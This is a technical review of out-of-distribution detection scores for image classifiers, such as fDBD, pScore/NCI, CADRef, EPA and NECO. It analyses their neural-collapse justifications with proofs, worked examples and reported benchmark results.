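Proposition 5.2 is meant to explain why ID and OOD features separate well at equal deviations. Liu and Qin call the set of points within 2σ of any class mean the dense region. They assume that OOD features lie outside it and that the ball around each mean fits entirely inside the region of its class. Under these assumptions, among features at the same deviation r, for r between σ and 5σ, those inside the dense region are on average further from the nearest boundary than those outside it. To prove this, they follow an arc from the direction of a class mean to a boundary, keeping r fixed, and show that the distance to the boundary decreases along the whole arc.

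The 2σ radius comes from the first version of Liu and Qin's paper, from December 2023, which treated two classes and two-dimensional features. In two dimensions, 86% of a Gaussian lies within 2σ of its mean. The published version allows any number of dimensions but keeps the same radius, which contains little of the Gaussian in high dimensions. The squared distance from the mean is a sum of one squared deviation per dimension, each averaging σ², so in P dimensions the distance concentrates around σ√P, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains.

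| Number of features | σ√P | Share of the Gaussian within 2σ of its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4σ | 86% |
| 10 | 3.2σ | 5.3% |
| 20 | 4.5σ | 0.005% |
| 512 | 22.6σ | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰ |

The last row is for a ResNet-18 like the one Liu and Qin used for CIFAR-10. A bound in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) implies that at least 99% of a 512-dimensional Gaussian lies between 18.9σ and 25.8σ from its mean.

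In Liu and Qin's own model, then, practically every ID feature lies outside the dense region, which is where they assume the OOD features to be. The range of r has the same problem, because a typical ID feature with 512 entries deviates by at least about 22.6σ, far above the limit of 5σ. Proposition 5.2 therefore describes a part of feature space where almost no ID images fall under the model. It also considers only the nearest boundary, as in the k = 1 version of the score, whereas fDBD uses an average.

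Both problems disappear if one applies the same model to the average distance. The class means sum to zero, so for a feature h of predicted class i the average over the other classes simplifies to

average distance = C (h·μ_i) / ((C − 1) L),

where L is the distance between any two class means. The squared distance from h to its class mean is

‖h − μ_i‖² = r² + ‖μ_i‖² − 2 h·μ_i.

At a fixed deviation r, a larger h·μ_i means a larger average distance to the boundaries and a smaller distance to the class mean. So if two features have the same deviation, the one closer to the mean of its predicted class always has the higher fDBD score. This is true for any radius of the dense region, including one slightly above σ√P, which would contain nearly all the ID features. This result is stronger than Proposition 5.2 because it ranks individual features, not just averages.

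The argument still assumes that OOD features lie further from the nearest class mean than ID features with the same deviation. No theorem about ID features can establish this assumption, but it is more plausible when the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. Detectors based on distance to class means make a similar assumption.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, argue that fDBD depends heavily on such separation. On a DenseNet, its AUROC fell from 97.23 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset to 89.25 with CIFAR-100, and its FPR95 rose from 13.86 to 50.57. This fits the theory, but the AUROC of KNN and of Energy fell further in the same test, so a harder task may explain much of the drop.

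### Conditioning is not division

The third result, Proposition B.1, addresses the division itself. Let x be the deviation of a feature and y its distance to the decision boundaries. The proposition uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. If x has the same distribution for ID and OOD features, then

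KL(y) ≤ KL(y given x),

where each side compares the ID distribution with the OOD distribution. In other words, ID and OOD features differ at least as much in their boundary distances when one compares them at equal deviations as when one ignores deviation.

The proof splits the divergence for the pair (x, y) in two ways:

KL(x) + KL(y given x) = KL(y) + KL(x given y).

By assumption KL(x) is zero, and KL(x given y) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

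Liu and Qin base the assumption on the ImageNet ablation, in which the deviation alone had an AUROC fairly close to 50. However, two distributions can have an AUROC of exactly 50 and still differ, for instance if one is more spread out than the other. The ID and OOD distributions in the ablation did differ, as the FPR95 figures show. The threshold that accepted 95% of ID images would also have accepted 95% of OOD images if the distributions were identical, but it accepted between 96.94% and 99.59%, with the highest rate on Textures.

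In the NCI paper, Liu and Qin themselves rely on the observation that OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin than ID features. *DAVIS* (2026) similarly finds lower average activations for OOD images in most feature dimensions. These findings are compatible with an AUROC near 50 for the deviation, because μ is not at the origin in a real network, so a feature can shrink towards zero without getting closer to μ.

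A weaker version of the result needs no assumption about x. Both terms on the right-hand side of the split above are at least zero, so the deviation x and the distance y together always distinguish ID from OOD at least as well as y alone.

The more serious gap lies between conditioning on x and dividing by x. Conditioning compares images separately at each deviation and could use a different threshold at each one. fDBD reduces x and y to the single number y/x and applies one threshold to all images. This can make detection better or worse, as a small example shows. Suppose that half of the ID images have a deviation of 1 and half have a deviation of 2, and that the same is true of the OOD images:

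| Relation between distance and deviation | ID distances at deviations 1 and 2 | OOD distances at deviations 1 and 2 | AUROC of y | AUROC of y/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.5 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Independent | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 100% | 75% |

Both cases satisfy the assumption of Proposition B.1, but the division improves detection in one and worsens it in the other. To argue that the division helps, Liu and Qin rely on the idealised classifier, in which distance is proportional to deviation. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show only that distance increases with deviation, which is a weaker condition. The improvements on all four ImageNet test sets are therefore better evidence for the division than Proposition B.1, which would be true even if dividing made detection worse.

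## Measuring alignment with the predicted class's weights

fDBD compares the predicted class with every other class. Liu and Qin's other score uses the weights of the predicted class alone. Its main part, pScore, measures how closely the deviation vector h − μ points in the same direction as that class's weight vector. (The full detector, NCI, adds a term for feature length.) The idea comes from two properties of neural collapse: the features of a class converge on their class mean, and the centred class means come to point along the weight vectors.

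### The convergence theorem

Liu and Qin combine the two properties in a theorem. As training approaches full collapse, every training feature h with predicted class c satisfies

h − μ → λ w_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ‖₂ / ‖w_c‖₂.

The factor λ rescales the weight vector to the length of the centred class mean. By this stage the network classifies every training image correctly, so the predicted class is also the true class. The proof has four steps:

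1. Collapse shrinks the average squared distance between training features and their class means to zero. With n training images, no single squared distance can exceed n times the average, so every feature converges on its class mean.
2. Write h − μ as (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ) and divide by ‖μ_c − μ‖₂. The first part vanishes, so (h − μ)/‖μ_c − μ‖₂ approaches a vector of length 1 in the direction of the centred class mean.
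3. By self-duality, this vector and w_c/‖w_c‖₂ converge.
4. By the triangle inequality, the gap between (h − μ)/‖μ_c − μ‖₂ and w_c/‖w_c‖₂ is at most the sum of the gaps in steps 2 and 3. Both go to zero, and multiplying by ‖μ_c − μ‖₂ gives the theorem.

Two conditions are missing from this proof. Step 2 fails if the class means shrink towards μ as fast as the features tighten around them, and the last multiplication fails if the class means move away from μ without limit. Defining collapse by the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, as Hui and colleagues do, removes the first problem. The second does not matter for pScore, which depends only on the direction of h − μ, because the cosine between h − μ and w_c still goes to 1.

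### The score and its cones

For an input with predicted class a,

pScore = cos(w_a, h − μ) · ‖w_a‖₂ = w_a·(h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖₂.

The second form shows that pScore is the length of the projection of w_a onto the direction of h − μ. Its maximum is ‖w_a‖₂, which it reaches when w_a and h − μ point the same way, as they do for a fully collapsed training feature.

In the three-class example, w₁ = (2, 0) and μ is at the origin:

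| Feature | Angle to w₁ | pScore |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 2 |
| (1, 1.5) | 56.3° | 1.109 |
| (2, 3) | 56.3° | 1.109 |

For the feature (1, 1.5), the dot product with w₁ is 2 and the deviation is 1.803, so the score is 2/1.803 = 1.109. Doubling the feature to (2, 3) doubles both numbers and leaves the score unchanged. The score is 1 on the boundary with either neighbouring class, 60° from w₁.

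A threshold τ on pScore accepts a feature if the cosine is at least τ/‖w_a‖₂. This limits the angle between w_a and the feature's direction from μ, so the accepted features for each class fill a cone with its tip at μ and its axis along w_a. The cone stops where the prediction changes. In the example, τ = 1.5 gives a cone that extends 41.4° to each side of w₁. It contains (1, 0) but neither of the other two features.

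A longer weight vector lowers τ/‖w_a‖₂ and so widens the cone. Liu and Qin want this because classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions. But the adjustment can widen the cone too much. If w₁ in the example becomes (4, 0), the region of class 1 grows from 60° to 70.9° on each side, while the cone grows from 41.4° to 68.0° and now covers nearly the whole region, including features close to the boundary.

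The opposite problem affects classes with short weight vectors. Since pScore never exceeds ‖w_a‖₂, a class whose weight vector is shorter than τ has no cone, and the detector flags every image assigned to it, including those that belong to the class. Neither problem arises at full collapse, where all weight vectors have the same length and all cones have the same width.

### Why the features need centring

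In a ResNet, h has no negative entries, so the features of two inputs are never more than 90° apart. But any two weight vectors in an ETF are more than 90° apart, so features of different classes cannot all point along their weight vectors unless one first subtracts μ.

To see the effect, move every feature in the three-class example by (5, 5), and adjust the biases so that the predictions stay the same. Suppose that the classes have fully collapsed, with each class mean at μ + w_c:

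| Class | Class mean | Cosine with w_c after subtracting μ | Cosine with w_c without subtracting μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 5) | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | (4, 6.73) | 1 | 0.49 |
| 3 | (4, 3.27) | 1 | −0.94 |

Without centring, a perfect member of class 3 looks like the opposite of its own class.

The theorem requires centring, but a detector can sometimes work without it. The example exaggerates the problem because it needs large biases. At full collapse the network must predict the class with the nearest mean, which requires w_c·μ + b_c to be the same for every class. If all the biases are zero, μ is therefore perpendicular to every weight vector, and omitting the centring only shrinks all the cosines at the class means by the same factor. This may be why CTM, the largest cosine between the uncentred h and any weight vector, was one of the strongest scores on far-OOD images in Claros-Olivares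 and Brockmeier's tests of convolutional networks.

### From training images to new images

Liu and Qin hypothesise that, for new images, ID features also move towards the weight vectors while OOD features stay further away, but the theorem does not establish this.

An experiment by Hui and colleagues suggests that the degree of collapse on the training set is a poor guide to how tightly new ID features will cluster. They trained a ResNet-18 on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images, from 12,500 to 50,000, and stopped each run at the same very low loss. With more training images, test features clustered more tightly around their class means, while training features clustered less tightly.

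A construction from the same paper shows that the OOD half of the hypothesis can fail completely. Take any classifier and add layers that replace its features with a vector that has a 1 in the position of the predicted class and 0 everywhere else. Hui and colleagues use this to show that even test features can collapse to a few points. But OOD images would map to the same points, because the network assigns every image a class. If the last layer's weights matched those points, pScore would be the same for every image assigned to a given class, whether ID or OOD. pScore can therefore be a useful detector only if ordinary networks do not collapse OOD features in this way.

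Liu and Qin followed a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 through training and averaged the cosine between h − μ and the predicted class's weight vector, separately for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN's house numbers. The average was consistently higher for the CIFAR-10 images. By epoch 50, their method reached an AUROC of 94.44, compared with 91.27 for the same network's softmax confidence. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 epochs or more to observe neural collapse, so detection does not require full collapse. This evidence covers only one network and one OOD dataset, and Liu and Qin do not make clear whether the 94.44 includes the term for feature length.

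Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how closely trained classifiers meet the self-duality condition. They scaled the full set of weight vectors and the full set of centred class means to the same overall size, then took the squared distance between the two sets. A distance d corresponds to an overall cosine of 1 − d/2, so 0 means perfect alignment and 2 means none. They compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer (ViT) that they fine-tuned after pretraining on other data:

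| Training set | VGG-13: distance | VGG-13: cosine | ViT: distance | ViT: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

The convolutional networks come close to the theorem's condition, while the transformers are far from it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a model that predicts from such measurements which of 22 scores will be competitive. It linked NCI and fDBD to classifiers whose class means differ from their weights, and CTM to strongly aligned ones. This fits poorly with the view that NCI works because of self-duality, which would suggest that NCI does best, relative to other scores, on well-aligned networks. However, the result concerns NCI's rank and not its absolute performance, and good alignment may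 simply help other scores more.

Experiments that change the amount of collapse during training also disagree. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, force features into a fixed ETF and report better OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class means, makes detection worse. An ETF fixes the angles between classes, whereas CenterLoss mainly tightens each class, so tighter clusters alone are not enough to improve detection.

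### Angle, plain cosine and distance

pScore is only one way to measure closeness to a weight vector. Liu and Qin compared it with two others on the ImageNet ResNet-50, using each score on its own. The first was the plain cosine between h − μ and w_a, without the factor ‖w_a‖₂. The second was the negative Euclidean distance

−‖(h − μ) − λ_a w_a‖₂, with λ_a = ‖μ_a − μ‖₂ / ‖w_a‖₂,

which takes the theorem literally and measures how far h − μ is from its predicted limit. The AUROCs were:

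| OOD set | Euclidean distance | Plain cosine | pScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 54.69 | 65.82 | 66.81 |
| NINCO (near) | 70.20 | 79.92 | 80.20 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 85.78 | 90.43 | 92.67 |
| Textures (far) | 87.07 | 91.36 | 91.87 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 78.46 | 89.00 | 90.51 |
| Average | 75.24 | 83.31 | 84.41 |

All the values are above 50, so ID features were closer to the weight vectors than OOD features by every measure. This supports the hypothesis on a second network.

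Most of the gain comes from using an angle instead of a distance, which adds 8 points on average. Liu and Qin attribute this to the scaling factor λ_a, which they consider unreliable before training has converged. The three-class example suggests a more specific reason, which is that the distance penalises an ID feature for being unusually long, even if its direction is perfect. With λ₁ = 1, the limit for class 1 is (2, 0). The feature (5, 0) points exactly along w₁ but is 3 away from that limit, whereas the ambiguous feature (1, 1.5) is only 1.803 away. A more accurate λ₁ would not help, because one length per class cannot fit features whose lengths vary.

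The factor ‖w_a‖₂ adds another 1.1 points on average, ranging from 0.3 on NINCO to 2.2 on iNaturalist. Liu and Qin infer that ID features are less compact in classes with longer weight vectors, so those classes need wider cones. This is plausible, but they do not report how spread out each class's features are. The factor also raises the scores of OOD images that the network assigns to those classes, and the result shows only that the benefit outweighed this drawback on one ResNet-50.

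### What the angle leaves out

Features at the same angle to the weight vector get the same pScore, whichever side of it they are on. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) also uses the direction in which a feature departs from the weight vector. It splits h into a part along w_a and a residual perpendicular to it. The residuals of ID images in the same class tend to point in a common direction, while those of OOD images do not. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate this direction. CORE computes the cosine between a new image's residual and the direction for its predicted class, puts this and the Energy score on a common scale, and adds them.

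Part of that common direction may come from μ, because CORE does not centre the features. If the classes had fully collapsed, the residual of h − μ would be zero and the residual of h would come entirely from μ. Yang and colleagues argue that real networks collapse only partly and keep a pattern specific to each class. CORE's AUROC averaged 84.9 over two CIFAR-100 and three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 80.6 for Energy alone. Yang and colleagues did not test pScore, so it is unclear how much the residual would add to it.

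### CADRef: distance from the class mean, split by sign

Ling, Chang and colleagues, in *CADRef*, a paper from the 2025 CVPR conference, centre each feature on the mean of its predicted class instead of the overall mean. Their simpler score, CARef, is the negative of the relative error

E = ‖h − μ_a‖₁ / ‖h‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. They compute μ_a by averaging over the training images that the network assigns to class a.

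CARef depends on a feature vector's length as well as its direction. If the mean of class 1 in the three-class example is (2, 0), the features (1, 0) and (1, 1.5) both have a relative error of 1, even though (1, 0) points in the same direction as the mean and is only too short, while (1, 1.5) points in a different direction. Their pScore values are 2 and 1.109, respectively.

CADRef brings in the weights by splitting the error into two parts. For each entry i, it checks whether the deviation h_i − μ_a,i has the same sign as the weight w_a,i. If so, the deviation raises the predicted class's logit above the logit at the class mean, and its absolute value goes into the positive error E_p. If not, the deviation lowers the logit and goes into the negative error E_n. Both errors are again relative to ‖h‖₁. The score is

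−( E_p / S(x) + E_n / S̄ ),

where S(x) is a logit-based score of the input, usually Energy, and S̄ is its average over the training set.

CADRef treats the positive and negative errors differently because of how they performed in experiments. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks and six OOD sets, the negative error alone had an AUROC of 87.70, almost the same as CARef's 87.74, while the positive error alone reached only 82.52. ID and OOD images with high Energy scores had similar positive errors. Dividing the positive error by S(x) lowers it more for ID images, whose Energy tends to be higher, and this raised its AUROC to 87.58. The complete CADRef score reached 88.19, compared with 84.92 for the best of ten older detectors. The split and the scaling together improved on CARef by less than half a point on average.

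CADRef also inherits the weaknesses of the logit score. On ImageNet-O, where Energy was close to chance at 50.25, CADRef scored 75.29, compared with 78.03 for CARef. On SSB-hard and NINCO, where Energy was somewhat informative, CADRef scored about 2 points higher than CARef.

### EPA: angle to the subspace of all classes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, also start from neural collapse and also use an angle, but they measure it to a subspace that all the classes share. At full collapse, the centred training features lie in the small subspace that the class means span. EPA first subtracts an origin o′ from every feature, where o′ is the point at which all logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible. It then finds the D directions in which a sample of training features is largest, and computes the angle θ between h − o′ and the subspace of those directions. Finally it adds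 the entropy H of the softmax probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes:

score = −(βθ + H).

The factor β is the largest entropy in the training sample divided by the smallest angle, so it needs no manual tuning. D must be chosen, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 for two convolutional networks and 512 for a Swin transformer.

The angle θ is zero for any feature in the subspace, whether the feature is ambiguous or clear. In the three-class example the features fill the whole plane, so with D = 2 the angle is zero for every input. Only the entropy separates (1, 0) from (1, 1.5), with values of 0.37 and 0.69. The angle is more useful when the feature space has many directions along which ID features have only small components. Averaged over three ImageNet networks and four OOD sets, the angle alone had an AUROC of 90.87, compared with 82.48 for entropy alone and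 92.71 for both together.

EPA's average also depended on the choice of origin, falling from 92.71 to 90.35 when o′ was replaced with μ, the origin that pScore uses. This drop is not a reason to switch pScore to o′. Its theorem holds for deviations from μ, and at full collapse the difference between μ and o′ is perpendicular to the subspace of centred features, so switching would add the same unrelated component to every feature.

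The scores differ considerably in what they need before use:

| Score | Taken from training data | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| pScore | μ | none |
| CARef | one mean per class | none |
| CADRef | one mean per class, average logit score | which logit score to use |
| EPA | basis of the subspace, β | D |
| CORE | one residual direction per class, mean and spread of both parts | none apart from the sample size |

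For an ImageNet network with 2,048 features, the class means for CADRef and the basis for EPA with D = 1,000 each contain about two million numbers, a thousand times as many as μ. It is unclear whether the extra storage leads to better detection than pScore, because neither Ling and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with pScore or NCI, and they used different networks and OOD sets from Liu and Qin.

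## How the two scores relate to each other and to logit-based scores

fDBD and pScore are equal up to a constant factor in an idealised classifier. The derivation below appears to be new. Liu and Qin treat the two scores as separate methods, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, which uses both, presents them as alternatives.

### When the two scores are equivalent

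Suppose the C weight vectors form an ETF and all logits are equal at the training mean μ. Let ℓ be the common length of the weight vectors and a the predicted class.

1. Because all logits are equal at μ, the biases drop out of the margins when we measure features from μ. The margin over class c is (w_a − w_c)·(h − μ).
2. Any two weight vectors have the dot product −ℓ²/(C − 1), so every pair is the same distance apart: ‖w_a − w_c‖₂ = ℓ√(2C/(C − 1)).
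3. The vectors of an ETF sum to zero, so the weights of the other classes sum to −w_a. The C − 1 margins therefore add up to C w_a·(h − μ).
4. Dividing this sum by C − 1, by the distance in step 2 and by the deviation ‖h − μ‖₂ gives

fDBD = √( C / (2(C − 1)) ) · cos(w_a, h − μ).

pScore is ℓ times the same cosine. The ratio of the two scores is the same for every input, so they rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test set. In the three-class example, the factor in front of the cosine is 0.866 and ℓ is 2, so fDBD should be 0.433 times pScore. It is: the scores are 0.866 and 2 at (1, 0), and 0.480 and 1.109 at (1, 1.5).

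Full neural collapse guarantees both conditions, so any disagreement between fDBD and pScore comes from how a real classifier deviates from it.

### What separates them in a real classifier

Without either assumption, fDBD still has a similar form:

fDBD = ‖u_a‖₂ · cos(u_a, h − μ) + g_a / ‖h − μ‖₂.

The vector u_a is the average of the differences w_a − w_c over all other classes c, with each difference rescaled to length 1 before averaging. The scalar g_a is the average over the same classes of the logit of a minus the logit of c at μ, with each difference divided by ‖w_a − w_c‖₂. The first term is pScore with u_a in place of w_a, and the second depends on how far the predicted class's logit already exceeds the others at μ.

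**Unequal weight lengths** affect pScore more than fDBD. An average of vectors of length 1 is never longer than 1, so ‖u_a‖₂ has an upper limit, while ‖w_a‖₂ has none. Doubling w₁ in the example from (2, 0) to (4, 0) is enough to make the rankings differ:

| Feature | Predicted class | pScore, w₁ = (2, 0) | fDBD, w₁ = (2, 0) | pScore, w₁ = (4, 0) | fDBD, w₁ = (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.109 | 0.480 | 2.219 | 0.524 |
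| (−1, 1.732) | 2 | 2.000 | 0.866 | 2.000 | 0.811 |

The second feature points exactly along w₂, and the first is 56.3° away from w₁. Both scores originally rank the second feature higher. The change doubles the first feature's pScore, so pScore now ranks it higher. Its fDBD rises by only 9%, so the fDBD ranking stays the same.

Unequal angles make u_a and w_a point in different directions. For example, the weight vectors of two similar dog breeds share a large component, so they lie close together. A feature halfway between the breeds can have a high pScore because it lines up with that component, but its fDBD is somewhat lower because it is close to the boundary between them.

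**A component shared by all classes** also affects only pScore. Adding the same vector to every weight vector shifts all the logits of an input equally, so the margins, probabilities and fDBD scores stay the same. But adding (1, 0) to all three original weight vectors raises the pScore of (1, 1.5) from 1.109 to 1.664 and lowers that of (−1, 1.732) from 2 to 1.5, which reverses their order.

An ETF has no shared component, because its vectors sum to zero. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) measures this zero-sum property separately, as a weaker condition than full collapse. Under plain gradient descent, the standard loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors, because its effects on the different classes cancel. The shared component therefore depends only on the starting weights and weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training. Optimisers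 that rescale each weight's update individually can break this cancellation.

**Unequal logits at the mean μ** affect only fDBD, through g_a. If class 1 in the original example has a bias of 1, its fDBD rises from 0.866 to 1.155 at (1, 0), but only to 0.895 at (10, 0), because the extra term shrinks as the deviation from μ grows. pScore is 2 at both points. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* argues that in a well-trained classifier μ should lie near the point where the logits are most nearly equal, which would keep g_a small.

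The two scores can differ considerably in practice. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Liu and Qin report an average AUROC of 86.05 for fDBD and 84.41 for pScore. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, pScore has the higher average, 90.47 compared with 89.36 for fDBD. On the same ResNet-18 with SVHN as the OOD set, the FPR95 is 56.99 for fDBD and 28.92 for pScore. Equivalent scores would have given identical results, so at least one of the conditions fails on each network. These results aren't enough to identify which one, but anyone with the network can check, because u_a and g_a depend only on the last layer and μ.

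### Length and angle in a logit

With zero biases, a logit is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

z_c = ‖h‖₂ · ‖w_c‖₂ · cos(w_c, h).

An input can therefore have a high maximum logit because its feature vector is long, because the predicted class has a long weight vector, or because the two vectors point in similar directions. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this decomposition to explain some detection errors. An OOD input can get a high score if its feature vector is long, or if the network assigns it to a class with a long weight vector or a large bias.

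pScore can also be written in terms of logits, with or without biases:

pScore = (logit of a at h − logit of a at μ) / ‖h − μ‖₂.

The class-weight alignment score is the average rate at which the predicted class's logit rises along the straight line from μ to h. If μ is at the origin and the biases are zero, the score equals the maximum logit divided by the length of h.

fDBD's numerator is a different combination of logits. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the average boundary distance is proportional to the maximum logit minus the mean of all the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* motivates LogitGap, a similar score, with an observation on a CLIP model: the mean logit was often similar for ID and OOD inputs, while the top logit was higher and the other logits lower for ID inputs. Subtracting the mean therefore probably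 discards little useful information.

The three-class example shows how the scores respond to length:

| Feature | Maximum logit | Energy | Softmax confidence | fDBD | pScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2.095 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 2.000 |
| (1, 1.5) | 2 | 2.514 | 0.598 | 0.480 | 1.109 |
| (2, 3) | 4 | 4.370 | 0.691 | 0.480 | 1.109 |
| (10, 15) | 20 | 20.018 | 0.982 | 0.480 | 1.109 |

The last three features point in the same direction, so fDBD and pScore do not change between them. Maximum logit and Energy grow with length and rank the ambiguous feature (2, 3) above the clear feature (1, 0). Energy also ranks (1, 1.5) above (1, 0), although their maximum logits are equal, because a strong runner-up class raises Energy. Softmax confidence initially gives the same ranking as fDBD and pScore, but it also grows with length and eventually ranks (10, 15) above (1, 0).

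In the decomposition, the maximum logit contains the cosine as a factor. Energy approximates this logit, so it also responds to alignment. This qualifies Liu and Qin's description of Energy as a score that uses the distance of features from the origin but largely overlooks how ID features cluster. However, a long feature can compensate for poor alignment in Energy, but not in pScore.

### Decoupling MaxLogit

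Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two input-dependent factors separately. They treated all weight vectors as equally long, as they are at full collapse, and left out the biases. MaxCosine is the largest cosine between h and any weight vector, and MaxNorm is the length of h. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with three different losses and averaged the AUROC over six OOD sets:

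| Training loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | Maximum logit | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the standard loss) | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard images) | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Center loss (pulls features to class means) | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 | 80.34 |

The cosine accounts for most of the detection performance. Multiplying it by the length, as the maximum logit does, lowered AUROC for two of the networks and made almost no difference for the third. Zhang and Xiang therefore put both parts on a common scale and added them instead, as λ · MaxCosine + MaxNorm. They chose λ by testing detection on images of random noise.

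The weighted sum did best on all three networks. With focal loss, length alone did worse than chance, but adding it to the cosine raised AUROC by 1.6 points. A quantity that is useless alone can therefore help when combined with another, as the deviation does in fDBD.

This method closely resembles the full NCI detector, which also adds a length term to an angle term. The main difference is that pScore, unlike MaxCosine, subtracts μ from the feature before computing the angle. pScore also keeps the length of the weight vector and always uses the predicted class, which may not be the class with the largest cosine.

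In Zhang and Xiang's experiments, greater self-duality also went with better detection by an angle-based score, as the reasoning behind pScore would suggest. They trained further networks whose last layer uses only cosines, and measured the distance between the class means and the corresponding weight vectors. With focal loss, the distance was 0.47 and MaxCosine had an AUROC of 90.90. With center loss, the distance was 1.17 and the AUROC was 77.40. However, changing the loss also changes other properties of the features, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

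### What the logits leave out, and NECO

Yang and colleagues point out that any component of a feature vector perpendicular to all the weight vectors has no effect on the logits. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048-dimensional feature vectors and 1,000 weight vectors, so a feature vector can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Maximum logit, Energy and softmax confidence cannot detect such a change.

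fDBD and pScore can detect it, because it usually changes the deviation. Suppose the three-class example has a third feature with a weight of zero for every class. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) then have identical logits, but the second is 2.236 times as far from μ. Its fDBD is 0.387 instead of 0.866, and its pScore is 0.894 instead of 2.

To separate this effect from the angle between classes, let p be the part of h − μ that lies in the subspace spanned by the weight vectors. Then

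cos(w_a, h − μ) = ( ‖p‖₂ / ‖h − μ‖₂ ) · cos(w_a, p).

The first factor is the share of the deviation's length that lies in the subspace, and the second measures how well the part in the subspace matches the predicted class. pScore is low if either factor is low.

NECO uses a share of this kind as its main signal. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, find the d directions in which the training features vary most, and compute

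NECO = ‖Ph‖₂ / ‖h‖₂,

where Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace of those directions, and d is a setting to choose. For vision transformers they multiply the result by the maximum logit, which adds information about the predicted class and adjusts the scale. This brings back the length of the feature, which the ratio had removed. If the biases are zero and the subspace contains the weight vectors, the multiplied score counts the share twice, because the maximum logit already contains it inside the cosine.

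Ben Ammar and colleagues base NECO on their observation that, as a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the average OOD feature became closer to perpendicular to the ID class means. They prove that if this trend and neural collapse are both complete, the average OOD feature has a NECO score of zero. As they acknowledge, individual OOD inputs can still have nonzero scores. Features on opposite sides of the origin can average to zero even if each lies entirely within the ID subspace.

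On ImageNet, the version with the maximum logit outperformed the logit scores. Its AUROC on a ViT-B/16 transformer, averaged over five OOD sets, was 94.05, compared with 92.99 for maximum logit and 93.45 for Energy. On a SwinV2 transformer, the corresponding figures were 80.56, 76.75 and 73.59.

NECO's results were more mixed on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 88.57 with SVHN as the OOD set, compared with 77.24 for maximum logit, but only 70.26 with CIFAR-10, compared with 75.44 for maximum logit. NECO probably did worse on CIFAR-10 because those images resemble the training images, so their features lie largely within the ID subspace. This weakness does not extend to every near-OOD set. On SSB-hard with a ResNet-50, Liu and Qin report an AUROC of 74.79 for NECO multiplied by the maximum logit, compared with 72.08 for Energy.

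## Feature length and the choices that still need tuning

By ignoring how far a feature lies from μ, pScore gives up a useful signal, because OOD features often lie closer to the origin than ID features. Liu and Qin bring the signal back by adding the length of h:

NCI(h) = pScore + α‖h‖₁.

Here ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm of h, and α is a positive weight that the user has to choose. In a ResNet, whose features have no negative entries, the added term equals the logit of an imaginary class whose weights are all α.

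Liu and Qin call the term a filter for features near the origin. It is a soft filter, because a long feature can make up for poor alignment if α is large enough, as in the three-class example:

| Feature | pScore | L1 norm | NCI, α = 0.01 | NCI, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.000 | 1 | 2.010 | 2.100 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.109 | 2.5 | 1.134 | 1.359 |
| (2, 3) | 1.109 | 5 | 1.159 | 1.609 |
| (10, 15) | 1.109 | 25 | 1.359 | 3.609 |

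With α = 0.1, the ambiguous feature (10, 15) overtakes the clear feature (1, 0), as it does under maximum logit and Energy.

No single α can suit all networks, because the right value also depends on the network's arbitrary scale. Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights halves every pScore but doubles the L1 norm, so α would have to be a quarter of its old value to give the same NCI ranking. fDBD removes this scale by dividing by the deviation.

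### Why OOD features tend to be short

Liu and Qin use neural collapse to explain why ID features are longer than OOD features. Training spreads the class means into an equiangular tight frame (ETF), and Liu and Qin argue that this requires ID features to be far enough from the origin. Training does not push OOD features outwards in the same way.

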